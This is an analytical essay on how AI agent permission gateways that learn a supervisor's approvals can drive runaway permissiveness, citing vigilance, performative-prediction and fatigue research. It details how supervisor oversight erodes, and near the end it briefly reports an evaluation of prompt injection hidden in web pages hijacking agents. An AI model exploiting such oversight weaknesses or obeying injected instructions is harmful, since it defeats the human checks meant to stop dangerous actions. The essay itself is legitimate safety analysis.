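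In Wolfe (2022), *How one block of trials influences the next*, 803 people judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. When people got feedback, rare melanomas again raised the criterion. Without feedback, the average criterion was 0.34 when half the images were melanomas and 0.31 when a fifth were, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The meta-analysis also found that feedback after every trial was associated with a shift 0.97 standard deviations larger (b = −0.97, 95% confidence interval −1.86 to −0.08). Summaries of performance after each block of trials made no clear difference, but all six of those estimates came from one publication. Since the average shift across all studies was 1.80, the search studies without feedback probably averaged between 0.8 and 1.8, still in the direction of more misses. So a lack of feedback does not by itself make people stricter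 about rare targets.

One reason may be that people can sometimes estimate prevalence without feedback. Someone searching luggage for guns is usually sure whether an object is a gun, and so can tell that guns are rare, whereas someone judging bluish-purple dots can't be sure how to classify them. Supervisors make both kinds of judgement. They may learn from their prompts that blatantly destructive commands are rare and read less carefully for them, but become stricter about doubtful actions such as a deployment to a test server. Nobody has tested whether both effects occur together.

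### What supervisors find out

The two effects make opposite predictions about a supervisor, and the predictions also depend on which way the gateway moves prevalence.

| | If the low-prevalence effect dominates | If concept change dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering makes danger rarer | Laxer | Stricter |
| Filtering makes danger more common | Stricter | Laxer |

Supervisors seldom learn whether an approval was a mistake, so they are more like the participants who got no feedback. If nothing else mattered, the low-prevalence effect should be weaker for them, and concept change might appear. If it did, a gateway that made danger rarer would make its supervisor stricter, and the supervisor's denials would counteract the gateway's change. This would be a negative response strength, which can make a loop oscillate instead of climbing steadily.

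There is good reason to doubt this reassuring prediction. People who already know that targets are rare can show the low-prevalence effect without any feedback, as Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe note in reviewing earlier work with medical images. Developers usually know this because they have seen hundreds of harmless prompts and expect more. The decline from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is consistent with this explanation, but also with others.

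Experience may matter for the same reason. In *Hip fracture or not*, Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2023) gave doctors and medical students sets of X-rays in which either 80% or 20% showed a fracture, with no feedback during the task. When fractures were rare, specialists who dealt with hip fractures in their daily work were more reluctant to report one, while the others were more willing to. The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.04), and neither group's own change was significant.

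Supervisors also get misleading feedback. If an approved command does harm that they don't notice, the task carries on and the approval appears to have been right. Wolfe describes a recognition-memory experiment by Han and Dobbins (2008) that deliberately created a similar situation. When the researchers told people that their misses were correct, the people became more reluctant to report a target. A supervisor whose harmful approvals appear to succeed might become laxer in the same way.

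Needless denials are often easier to notice than harmful approvals, because the agent stops, asks again or finds a clumsier solution. This draws attention to the drawbacks of being strict. When Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota gave people exaggerated feedback about missed cancers, the participants became much more willing to report a cancer, so it matters which errors people hear about. In ordinary use, a supervisor probably hears more about denials that held up the work than about approvals that did hidden damage.

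These points suggest that supervisors are more likely to become laxer when danger is rare. That judgement depends on which laboratory conditions most resemble their work, and it could change if developers received prompt, reliable reports of the harm they had approved. Even accurate feedback could make them laxer if it mostly confirmed that their approvals had been safe. Feedback on planted dangers might have the opposite effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) found that people missed fewer rare targets when experimenters added trials with known targets and gave feedback on them, although the benefit was mostly limited to the kind of target planted.

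The supervisor may also fail to notice that the gateway has changed the prevalence. In the blood-cell study, after a run with feedback in which blast cells were rare, novices kept a criterion of about 0.9 in the next run, which had no feedback, even though half of the cells were now blast cells. In Wolfe's skin-lesion study, the influence of a run with feedback did not clearly fade with longer gaps between runs, some of which lasted more than a day.

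This inertia would matter most under gateway A. A developer might spend months reviewing every action by hand, when 2% are harmful, and then switch to gateway A, where 6.2% of the actions they are asked to approve are harmful. If their criterion stays at 0 when the best value is now −0.58, they approve about 16% of the harmful actions they see instead of 6%. In Yan's brief experiment, too, participants did not become stricter when a filter made overreaching actions more common.

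### From images to agent actions

Reading a prompt can involve searching or judging, and each type of experiment applies to one of these tasks. A long shell script may contain one harmful line, so the supervisor has to look for it, and people tend to give up a search sooner when targets are rare. A request to publish a new version of a website may be clear but still hard to decide on. The ethics-board study is a better guide to that kind of prompt, although its participants had nothing to lose if they approved a bad proposal.

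Changes in prevalence are also much larger in the laboratory than at these gateways. In the meta-analysis, each extra percentage point between the two conditions was associated with a further criterion shift of about 0.054 standard deviations. At that rate, gateway A's rise from 2% to 6.2% would move the criterion by about 0.2 standard deviations, and gateway B's fall to 1.6% would move it by 0.02. These figures are rough because the smallest gap in the data was 25 points. At very low prevalence, the ratio between the two rates may matter more than the difference, in which case tripling the rate of danger could have a larger effect. Few of the studies had a prevalence below 1%, though many supervisors may work with rates that low.

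Researchers also disagree about what causes the misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared on 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, a gateway could reduce misses by keeping its supervisor attentive, even if danger stayed as rare.

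Levari and colleagues removed most of the clear threats but left plenty of clearly harmless cases. An adaptive gateway removes clear cases of both kinds, so the supervisor has few obvious examples of either to compare against. The supervisor's own answers also help determine how often danger appears next, whereas the experimenters decided in advance when targets would become rare.

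## When does repeated relearning settle?

An adaptive gateway settles if each change in its estimate of the supervisor's tolerance changes the actual tolerance by a smaller amount. Suppose the gateway raises its estimate by one unit. If the supervisor then becomes half a unit more tolerant, the gateway's next correction is smaller, and the corrections shrink toward zero. If the supervisor becomes 1.2 units more tolerant, each correction is larger than the one before.

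Nobody has measured this response in real supervisors, so the mathematics shows only what would follow from a response of a given size. A real gateway also breaks some of the rule's assumptions.

### Performative prediction

A prediction is performative if making it changes the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the borrower a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

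Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whichever model somebody deploys. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed data with a distribution map, D(θ), the rule that says what data will appear once a model with parameters θ is in use. For a gateway, θ is everything it has learned about its supervisor, and D(θ) is the mix of prompts and answers it would collect if it ran with those settings. Repeated retraining then means

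θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θₜ)

where z is one data point, such as an action and the supervisor's answer, and the loss ℓ measures how badly the model predicts it. Each new model is the best fit to the data that the previous model produced.

A stable point is a model that this procedure leaves unchanged. It need not be the performative optimum, which is the model with the lowest loss on the data it produces. One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples is a coin whose chance of heads rises with the prediction. With one choice of numbers, the stable model predicts heads 77% of the time and is exactly right. The optimum predicts 90%, which raises the true chance to 80%. That prediction is off by ten points, but its average squared error is lower than the stable model's because the coin has become less random. A gateway might gain in the same way from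 a more tolerant supervisor, but that is a separate question from whether it settles.

Three quantities decide whether retraining converges. The response strength, ε, is how far the data move per unit change in the model. Perdomo and colleagues measure that movement as the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift the data points to turn one set of data into the other. The smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the model or a data point moves by one unit. The strong convexity, γ, is a minimum curvature, which makes the slope rise by at least γ for every unit of distance from the best model. If

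ε < γ/β

then retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model.

To see why, take two gateways whose settings are a distance d apart, and retrain each on its own data. Their data differ by at most εd. This changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd, so at the first gateway's new best model, the second gateway's loss has a slope of at most βεd. Because the slope rises by at least γ per unit of distance, the second gateway's best model is at most βεd/γ from the first's. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the gateways by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining shrinks the distance towards zero, and every starting model ends up in the same place.

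The condition cannot be loosened in general, because Perdomo and colleagues show that, for any β and γ, retraining can fail to converge once ε reaches γ/β. These are worst cases, though, and a particular loop may settle at a response strength well above the theorem's limit.

### A one-number gateway

The simplest gateway that shows this behaviour learns a single number, θ, its current estimate of the supervisor's tolerance. Suppose the supervisor's actual tolerance is

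T = T₀ + sθ

where T₀ is the part that does not depend on the gateway, and s is the response strength. If s is positive, a more permissive gateway makes its supervisor laxer. If s is negative, it makes them stricter, as prevalence-induced concept change might. The gateway relearns by choosing the θ with the smallest squared error, (T − θ)², which simply means setting θ to the tolerance it has just observed. Squared error has the same β and γ here, so the theorem's condition becomes |s| < 1.

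The table starts with T₀ = 1 and a gateway that correctly estimates the supervisor's original tolerance of 1.

| Response strength s | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | −0.20 | 1.24 | −0.49 | Swings ever more widely |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.63 | Settles at 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.88 | Settles at 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.80 | 2.44 | 2.95 | Settles at 5 |
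| 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | Climbs by 1 every round |
| 1.2 | 2.20 | 3.64 | 5.37 | Climbs faster every round |

The stable point is T₀/(1 − s), and each round multiplies the gateway's distance from it by s. With s = 0.5, the distance halves each round. With s = 1.2, a stable point still exists at −5, but each round moves the gateway 20% farther from it. A gateway that starts above −5 keeps rising, and one that starts below −5 becomes stricter without limit.

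The loop can settle at a tolerance far from the supervisor's original one. At s = 0.8, it satisfies the theorem and settles at five times the original tolerance. The supervisor has seen no evidence that the actions are less risky, so this is runaway permissiveness even though the tolerance eventually settles. Whether a tolerance of 5 is safe depends on which actions it allows.

The level where tolerance settles is also very sensitive to s near the limit. That level is 5 times the original when s = 0.8, 10 times at 0.9 and 20 times at 0.95. If s were measured as 0.8 ± 0.1, tolerance could settle anywhere from 3.3 to 10 times its original level.

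Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses the same recursion for any predicted outcome with a fixed part and a part proportional to the prediction. Plain retraining converges when |s| is below 1, and there is no stable point at s = 1. Hardt also shows that the recursion holds when the data are yes-or-no answers. If the chance of approval is Φ(T₀ + sθ), where Φ is the S-shaped curve in Ou's model, and the gateway fits its estimate with the loss that matches this curve, θ follows the same path as in the table.

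On Ou's scale, a tolerance of 1 for some kind of action means that the supervisor approves it 84% of the time. At s = 0.5, the loop would raise approval to 98%. At s = 0.8, the supervisor would end up denying fewer than one in three million prompts.

No figure for s exists, and the gap is not limited to gateways. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), who surveyed the field in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, know of no work that recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of real models. The case of the code reviewers who came to approve more of the agents' work can't provide a value either, because no gateway was learning from them. There was therefore no change in a gateway's estimate to compare with the change in their approvals.

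### When one kind of action affects another

A real gateway estimates tolerance for many kinds of action, and a supervisor who relaxes about one may relax about others. Response strengths that look safe separately can then cause a runaway together.

Suppose a developer's tolerance for package installs rises by 0.6 for each unit in the gateway's estimate for installs, and by 0.5 for each unit in its estimate for test deployments. Suppose the same is true of deployments, with the roles reversed. Each kind of action has a response strength of 0.6 to its own estimate, which would settle at 2.5 if the other estimate had no effect. But when both estimates start at 1 and rise together, each follows

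θ → 1 + 1.1θ

and goes to 2.1, 3.31 and 4.64. Hardt's general version of the recursion covers this case. It replaces s with a table of response strengths, one for each pair of action types, and convergence depends on the whole table. An experimenter who changed the gateway's treatment of installs and looked only at installs would measure 0.6 and miss the runaway.

Ou's gateway creates some of this coupling by counting an answer about one action towards similar actions. The supervisor's habits may add more.

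Response strengths can also vary over time. A developer might follow the gateway closely during a rushed release and much less in a quiet month. Hardt shows that if the strengths stay below some fixed number less than 1, two gateways' estimates for the same supervisor will approach each other even if they start out different. The estimates may not settle at a fixed value, though, because the stable point moves as circumstances change.

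### Supervisors who adapt slowly

In the basic theory, people respond fully to each new model before the next one arrives. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't specify how long this takes. Drivers might adjust to a navigation app within hours, while loan applicants might need years to adjust to a bank's new model. A supervisor's habits presumably change over days or weeks, but Ou's gateway can update after every click.

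Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, extend the theory to people with memory. They replace the distribution map with a transition map, in which the next data depend on the current data as well as on the deployed model. In one of their examples, each round mixes the old data with the response to the new model. Put into the one-number gateway, this gives

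new tolerance = (1 − m) × old tolerance + m × (T₀ + sθ)

where m is the share of the remaining adjustment that the supervisor makes in one round. If the gateway relearns every round, its distance from the stable point is now multiplied by 1 − m(1 − s) instead of s.

For a positive s, this factor is below 1 exactly when s is below 1, whatever the value of m. Slow adaptation therefore delays a runaway but does not change the limit on s. With s = 1.2 and m = 0.1, the estimate takes 28 rounds to pass 5.37, which it reached in three rounds without memory. Slow adaptation also delays settling. At s = 0.8, the gateway gets within 5% of the value where it settles after 138 rounds instead of 13.

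The delay makes the two cases hard to tell apart early on. After ten rounds at m = 0.1, the estimate is about 1.7 if s is 0.8 and about 2.3 if s is 1.2. Both estimates have risen slowly and almost linearly, and ordinary noise in the supervisor's answers could easily hide that the first is slowing down and the second is speeding up.

Memory does help when s is negative. At s = −1.2, a supervisor who makes half of the adjustment each round brings the estimate from 1 to 0.40 and then to 0.46, almost exactly the stable point. With a supervisor who adjusted fully each round, the estimate would swing more and more widely. Memory helps because the gateway relearns before the supervisor has finished overreacting. If the gateway waited for the supervisor to finish adjusting before each update, as in a delayed scheme that Brown and colleagues also study, the swings would return.

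The gateway's memory has the same effect as the supervisor's. If the gateway blends each new observation with its old estimate instead of replacing the estimate, the same formula applies, with m as the weight on the new observation. Ou's forgetting rate has a similar effect. In this model, faster forgetting speeds up a runaway but cannot start one, although it can start an oscillation.

A different kind of memory appears to lower the limit. In another of Brown and colleagues' examples, the previous state adds to the response instead of mixing with it:

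new tolerance = 1 + ε × old tolerance + ε × θ

Retraining now converges only if ε is below ½. At ε = 0.6, the estimate follows 1 + 1.2θ, the same runaway as in the last row of the table. The limit has moved only because ε here measures a single round of adjustment. If the gateway held its estimate fixed, the supervisor's tolerance would keep rising until it had gained 1.5 units for each unit of θ. Measured this way, the response strength passes 1 exactly where ε passes ½. A short trial would therefore record 0.6 and give false reassurance, because convergence depends on how far the supervisor's tolerance eventually moves.

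In both versions so far, the gateway measures tolerance exactly. Li and Wai (2021), in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, study a learner that updates after every noisy observation of people who adjust gradually from their previous state. This is closer to a gateway that learns from clicks. They prove convergence under the same limit on ε as in the version without memory. One of their simulations is equivalent to the one-number gateway with T₀ = 10 and s = 0.1. The noise is so large that single observations are almost useless, but the estimate still approaches the stable point of 11.1. In a second simulation, with credit-scoring data, the learner converged more slowly when people adapted more slowly.

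Li and Wai's learner converges to the stable point by taking smaller and smaller steps. With steps of constant size, it would end up fluctuating around that point. Ou's gateway keeps discounting old answers, so its estimate should fluctuate too, and a rise over a few days could be just part of that fluctuation.

### Where a real gateway strains the theorem

Cut-offs make a gateway's influence on the supervisor change abruptly. Suppose the upper cut-off is 0.9 and an agent runs some command 30 times a day. The supervisor sees 30 prompts a day if the predicted approval probability is 0.899 and none if it is 0.901. If exposure to prompts affects tolerance, a tiny change in the gateway can produce a large change in the supervisor, so no finite ε can bound the response.

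Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, argue that such jumps are common wherever people act on a prediction only when it crosses a fixed threshold. In their example, Wisconsin's public schools select students for extra help when their predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold, and the students' actual chance of graduating jumps at that threshold.

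A jump in how the outcome responds to the model's estimate can remove the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues give an example where the outcome is 1 when the estimate is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining makes the estimate alternate between 1 and 0 for ever. A gateway could behave like this if fatigue drives approvals. When its estimate of the developer's tolerance is low, it asks constantly, and the tired developer approves everything. The estimate then becomes very high, so the gateway asks only occasionally. The rested developer reads each prompt and denies it, and the estimate falls again.

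A jump in the other direction can create extra stable points. Suppose a supervisor's tolerance is 1 while the gateway's estimate is below 2, but rises to 4 once the estimate reaches 2, perhaps because the supervisor stops reading carefully when the gateway seems to handle most things. Estimates of 1 and 4 are then both stable. The estimate could stay at 1 for months, with no gradual rise for anyone to notice, until a run of chance approvals pushed it to 2. It would then move to 4 and stay there.

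These jumps may be less severe in practice. A gateway that handles hundreds of kinds of action will rarely push many of them over a cut-off at once, so the total number of prompts should change fairly smoothly. But a supervisor who responds to one kind of action in particular will still see a jump.

The other difficulty is that the loss that matches Ou's curve Φ, called probit loss, has no useful minimum curvature. If the gateway already predicts an approval with 99.9% probability, one more approval gives almost no information about whether the true tolerance is 3 or 5. The curvature of the loss for an approval is 0.64 at an estimate of 0 and only 0.013 at an estimate of 3. Even squared error loses its minimum curvature when a model has several parameters, as Farina and Perdomo note, because an answer about an install may carry no information about deployments. Adding a penalty on large estimates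 restores the curvature, and with it a guarantee, but also biases the estimates.

For a one-number gateway with probit loss and estimates between −3 and 3, the theorem guarantees convergence only if |s| is below about 0.01. Hardt's result puts the actual limit for the same loop at 1, about a hundred times higher, because it tracks the best-fitting estimate directly instead of relying on worst-case bounds. A gateway that fails the theorem's condition may therefore still settle.

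Hardt's result assumes unlimited answers about every kind of action, whichever model is in use, and a gateway that stops asking breaks that assumption. For example, in the loop with T₀ = 1 and s = 0.5 on Ou's scale, the first round of relearning moves the estimate to 1.5. Once the gateway is reasonably sure of that figure, it predicts that the supervisor will approve about 93% of the time. This is above a cut-off of 0.9, so it stops prompting. The loop for that action then has no new evidence to learn from, and it stops without having settled or diverged.

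### Mixtures of models

Farina and Perdomo obtain a form of stability without assuming anything about how people respond. They look for a stable mixture of models rather than a single stable model, and the learner picks at random from the mixture each time. A mixture is stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced.

Farina and Perdomo's proof uses algorithms that have "no regret". Regret is an algorithm's total loss minus that of the best fixed model chosen with hindsight. An algorithm has no regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero, whatever the data. Many standard methods have no regret, including gradient descent with shrinking steps. Since the guarantee holds even against an opponent who chooses the worst possible data, it also holds when the data come from people reacting to the models. The proof shows that a random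 choice among all the models such an algorithm has produced is stable up to the average regret, even if people's responses are strong or have jumps.

If the alternating gateway retrains only on the latest answers, its estimate swings between 0 and 1 forever. If it starts at 0 and retrains on its entire history, its estimates go 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on, approaching one half. No single estimate is stable, because the developer's response still flips at one half. But as a group, the estimates become as good as any fixed estimate could have been.

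Two things limit what this result means for supervisors. First, the guarantee for retraining covers a learner that gives its whole history equal weight, whereas Ou's gateway deliberately discounts old answers. Second, a gateway can grow more and more permissive until it reaches a limit and still count as stable in this sense. The proof assumes that losses are bounded, which in practice means that estimates must stay within some range. Suppose the one-number gateway has s = 1.2 and its estimate may not go above 10. Retraining raises the estimate to 10, where the supervisor's tolerance is 13. The best estimate within the permitted range is still 10, so the gateway is stable at the most permissive setting it is allowed.

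Farina and Perdomo write that common learning methods "prevent runaway feedback loops", meaning loops in which there is always a reason to change the model again. There is no such reason when a gateway is stuck at its ceiling, so their result does not rule that case out. Their extension to people with memory has the same limitation, because it compares the gateway's predictions with those of a fixed model on the answers the supervisor actually gave, not on the answers the supervisor would have given under a different gateway.

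### Past the limit

When the response strength is above 1 and plain retraining fails, another method might still find a stable point. With one number, the formula T₀/(1 − s) gives it directly as −5. With many numbers, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that almost as soon as εβ/γ exceeds 1, finding a stable point becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player would gain by changing strategy alone, and an efficient method for finding one is unlikely to exist.

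Hard cases arise even with squared error and a response that is a linear function of the estimates, as in the one-number gateway. They differ from that gateway in having many estimates that affect one another and must each stay between 0 and 1. Farina and Perdomo's mixtures avoid this difficulty because they do not require a single stable model.

A learner can also become unpredictable when the response is strongly negative. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study learners for whom a higher prediction lowers the outcome. These learners adjust a set of weights that must add up to 1, so their estimates cannot swing ever more widely as they do in the table. Piliouras and Yu prove that with a fixed learning rate and large enough influence, the estimates can repeat in cycles of any length or move chaotically. In the chaotic case, two learners with almost identical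 starting points come close together and drift apart again indefinitely. The result holds for a single learner as well as for several.

In one simulation, a learner whose influence corresponds to a response strength of −14 never settled at a learning rate of 0.05, but smaller learning rates brought it to its stable point of 0.7. It is hard to imagine a supervisor responding that strongly, since they would have to become 14 units stricter for every unit the gateway became more permissive. But a gateway that made large corrections after each answer could also fail to settle with a weaker response, because settling depends on the learning rate and the influence together.

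## If the loop settles, is the result safe?

A gateway has settled when its predictions match its supervisor's answers and relearning no longer changes the predictions. The two can match completely even when both are wrong about which actions are dangerous, so a settled gateway can let harmful actions run.

The study in which 1,053 testers each saw one planted dangerous command illustrates how a gateway can agree with its supervisors without being safe. According to Anthropic, auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Auto mode and the testers made the same decision on about 23% of the commands. A gateway that allowed every command would have stopped none of them, but it would have agreed with 86% of the testers.

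Researchers judge permission predictors by how often they match the user's own decision. By this measure, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* reports an accuracy of 85.1%, or 94.4% for high-confidence predictions. These figures measure how well software could stand in for its users, but not whether the users chose well.

Once the one-number gateway settles, its prediction error also can't be used to detect that the supervisor's tolerance has changed. The error is zero wherever the gateway settles, even at five times the original tolerance.

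In other settings, a stable model can even be bad by its own measure. Perdomo and colleagues identify conditions under which stable models lie close to the performative optimum, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives a case where retraining converges to the model with the highest loss. The data are a single value, z = εθ, where θ is the model's parameter, and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, the condition for convergence holds. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so a model that starts at 4 moves to 3, then 2.25, and approaches 0. Its loss on the data it produces is −θ²/4, which rises from −4 to −2.25 to −1.27 and peaks at the stable point. Each new model fits the previous data better than the old model did, but deploying it changes the data so that the loss ends up higher than before.

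### Learning from decisions the model has influenced

*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) studies what happens when a firm trains a model on human decisions that earlier versions of the model influenced. In its example, a healthcare company trains a diagnostic model on doctors' diagnoses. The company treats these diagnoses as correct because establishing the true one for every patient would cost too much. Doctors then use the model's suggestions, and their new diagnoses train the next version.

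Sühr and colleagues describe this process with a curve. The horizontal axis is the quality of the model, judged against the truth, and the vertical axis is the quality of the decisions people make with its help. A 45-degree line marks where the two are equal. Where the curve lies above the line, people improve on the model, and the next version learns from better decisions. Where it lies below, people using the model do worse than the model alone, and the next version is worse. The process stops where the curve meets the line. A continuous curve must meet the line at least once and may meet it several times.

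Suppose that quality runs from 0 to 100 and that people using a model of quality q make decisions of quality 2q − 60, but never below 30 or above 90. The decisions are then exactly as good as the model when q is 30, 60 or 90. If each new version of the model perfectly reproduces the latest decisions, as Sühr and colleagues assume, a firm whose first model is slightly below 60 ends up at 30, while a firm whose first model is slightly above 60 ends up at 90.

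| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality at firm A | 65 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Quality at firm B | 55 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 30 |

Neither firm can see these numbers, because it has no record of the truth. At both firms, every new model matches the doctors' latest diagnoses perfectly. The doctors change some of its suggestions for a while and then stop. Firm B could easily take this as a sign that its model has become good.

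The number of prompts could fall whether the supervisor's answers are getting better or worse. If the gateway handles routine actions well, the supervisor has time to review the rest carefully, and the gateway learns from better answers. But if the supervisor sees few prompts and concludes that little can go wrong, the answers it learns from get worse.

### What the knapsack experiment found

To estimate a real curve, Sühr and colleagues used knapsack problems, in which people choose the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. A computer can find the best solution, so the researchers could compare every decision with the best one. The study had 1,408 participants, of whom 1,289 remained in the analysis. Each participant had ten problems, each with 18 items and a three-minute limit.

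Some participants saw suggestions from one of six models, whose solutions averaged between 72% and 92% of the maximum value. People with the weakest model reached 89.4%, and those with the strongest reached 92.6%. People with the same bonus but no model reached 90.9%. Participants therefore improved on the weakest model by about 17 points but on the strongest by only about half a point, a difference that could be chance. This means the curve meets the line near 92%, and a firm that started anywhere between 72% and 92% should end up there.

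Higher pay made no difference. People who worked without a model or a bonus reached 89.7%, and average results under three bonus rates were between 88.6% and 90%.

The experiment estimated a curve but did not run the loop. None of the six models learned from the participants, because the researchers trained them all on optimal solutions to save money. They also tested no model below 72%, where a downward spiral might begin. The predicted equilibrium also depends on how quality is measured. When Sühr and colleagues counted only perfect solutions, people improved on every model, so there was no stable point in the range they tested.

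The results are an even weaker guide to approvals. Participants could see the value of both their own solution and the model's, yet they sometimes submitted the worse one. A permission prompt shows no equivalent figure for harm, so supervisors will find it harder to notice when their own judgement is worse than the gateway's. A good average can also include rare disasters. Losing 8% of a knapsack's value is minor, but a supervisor who handles 92% of actions well might still approve the one that deletes a customer database.

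The pay result also doesn't establish that incentives would fail with supervisors. The participants already earned more than the UK minimum wage, mostly reported trying hard, and had little room to improve on 90%, while Anthropic's testers had much more room to improve.

Another experiment ran part of a loop with real people, and their judgement got worse. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked 50 people whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. New participants then judged each group before seeing the classifier's answer for it. Their first answers went from 50% "sad", before they had seen any of the classifier's answers, to 61% in the last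 block of trials.

The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a three-point bias added, the bias stayed at three points. A gateway's upper cut-off can exaggerate a supervisor's tendency to approve in a similar way, since an action the supervisor would approve 92% of the time may run every time. But supervisors do not usually see the gateway's own verdict when they are asked about an action, so any influence on their judgement would have to be less direct. The loop can also improve people's judgement, as Glickman and Sharot found when participants worked with an accurate AI.

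### A supervisor who tires

Fatigue is one reason a supervisor's decisions might get worse. In Turan's simulation of a tiring supervisor, reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of referrals so far and C is the supervisor's capacity, the number of referrals they can handle before their reliability starts to fall.

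Turan labelled 42 of the 125 test actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The simulation counts the last two groups, 83 actions in total, as dangerous. Fixed rules or an AI model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. The gateway referred actions above a cutoff score to the supervisor and let the rest run. A dangerous action got through if the gateway allowed it or the supervisor missed it. Turan then varied the cutoff to find the safest share of actions to refer.

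| Supervisor's capacity | Safest share to refer | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if all actions are referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The amount of danger let through is therefore U-shaped, with its lowest point at 64% to 72%. The assumed fatigue explains most of this. A gateway that refers nothing lets all 83 dangerous actions run. If it refers everything, the result can be estimated almost entirely from the formula, without knowing anything about the actions. With a capacity of 25, average reliability over 125 referrals is 48%, so the supervisor would miss about 52% of the dangerous actions if they were evenly spread. Turan's 57% is slightly higher, presumably because more of them came late in the sequence.

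Each referral also makes the later ones less reliable. Adding one harmless action to the front of a long queue moves every later referral back a place. Across the queue, the losses in reliability add up to 0.8, the full drop from 100% to 20%. If two-thirds of the later referrals are dangerous, as in the full test set, referring that one harmless action lets through about 0.5 more dangerous actions on average.

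The U-shape also requires the gateway to sort actions better than chance. If it referred actions at random, each extra referral would still raise the expected number of dangerous actions caught, so referring everything would be safest.

The simulation is therefore a warning that asking supervisors for approval more often can backfire, but its 64% figure can't be used to predict how a real gateway would perform. Turan's simulated supervisor makes no mistakes when fresh, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, a smaller share than Turan's supervisor catches when exhausted. Two-thirds of the simulation's test actions are also dangerous, far more than in ordinary work.

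Turan credits the idea of a tiring expert to Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their simulated expert improves during a short warm-up, then declines along an S-shaped curve and recovers before the next session. On four sets of images, sharing the work between this expert and a classifier was more accurate than giving it all to either one. They based the curve on psychological research and did not fit it to people supervising agents, so their result adds little independent evidence about supervisors.

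Nothing in an adaptive gateway's learning would lead it to the bottom of Turan's U, because it stops asking when it can predict the supervisor's answer, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose 2% of package installs are dangerous and the gateway can't tell which. A fresh supervisor who catches every dangerous install and approves the rest approves 98% of installs. An exhausted one who catches only a fifth of the dangerous installs and approves everything else approves 99.6%. Both rates are above a cut-off of 0.9, so the gateway would stop asking either supervisor once it had enough answers.

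A system can adapt to a tiring person if it learns whether that person was right. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) describe one that tracks whether an expert's recent answers were correct and uses this to decide which cases to refer to that expert. They based some of their simulated experts on real people who labelled images. Nine of those people passed the attention checks but were more than ten percentage points less accurate in the second half of their sessions. The system adapted better than methods that ignored time, but it needed somebody to verify the answers. A gateway that learns only from approvals and denials has no such verification.

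### When rising permissiveness is correct

If the agent has really become safer, a supervisor should approve more. Suppose an update cuts the share of harmful actions from 2% to 0.5%, while a harmful approval is still 49 times as bad as a needless denial and the supervisor's discrimination, d′, is still 2. Then c should rise from 0 to 0.70, according to the formula for the best criterion. The table gives the results for 1,000 actions, assuming the supervisor sees them all, and adds a case where the criterion rises but the agent has not improved.

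| | Harmful actions proposed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions denied | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent, c = 0 | 20 | 3.2 | 156 | 83% |
| Safer agent, c = 0.70 | 5 | 1.9 | 44 | 95% |
| Original agent, c = 0.70 | 20 | 7.6 | 44 | 94% |

With the safer agent, the supervisor approves 38% of the harmful actions instead of 16%, but fewer harmful actions get through and the supervisor interrupts the work far less often. A gateway that prevented this change in the supervisor's criterion would make the supervisor's job harder and leave more harm in place. If the agent has not improved, the same change more than doubles the number of harmful approvals. The approval rates in the two cases differ by only about one percentage point.

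Agents do differ this much in risk. In an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tested whether instructions hidden in web pages and other material could hijack an agent. On average, 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with their permission safeguards switched off, compared with 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Judging by this kind of risk alone, a developer who switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to one of Anthropic's models would have good reason to approve more.

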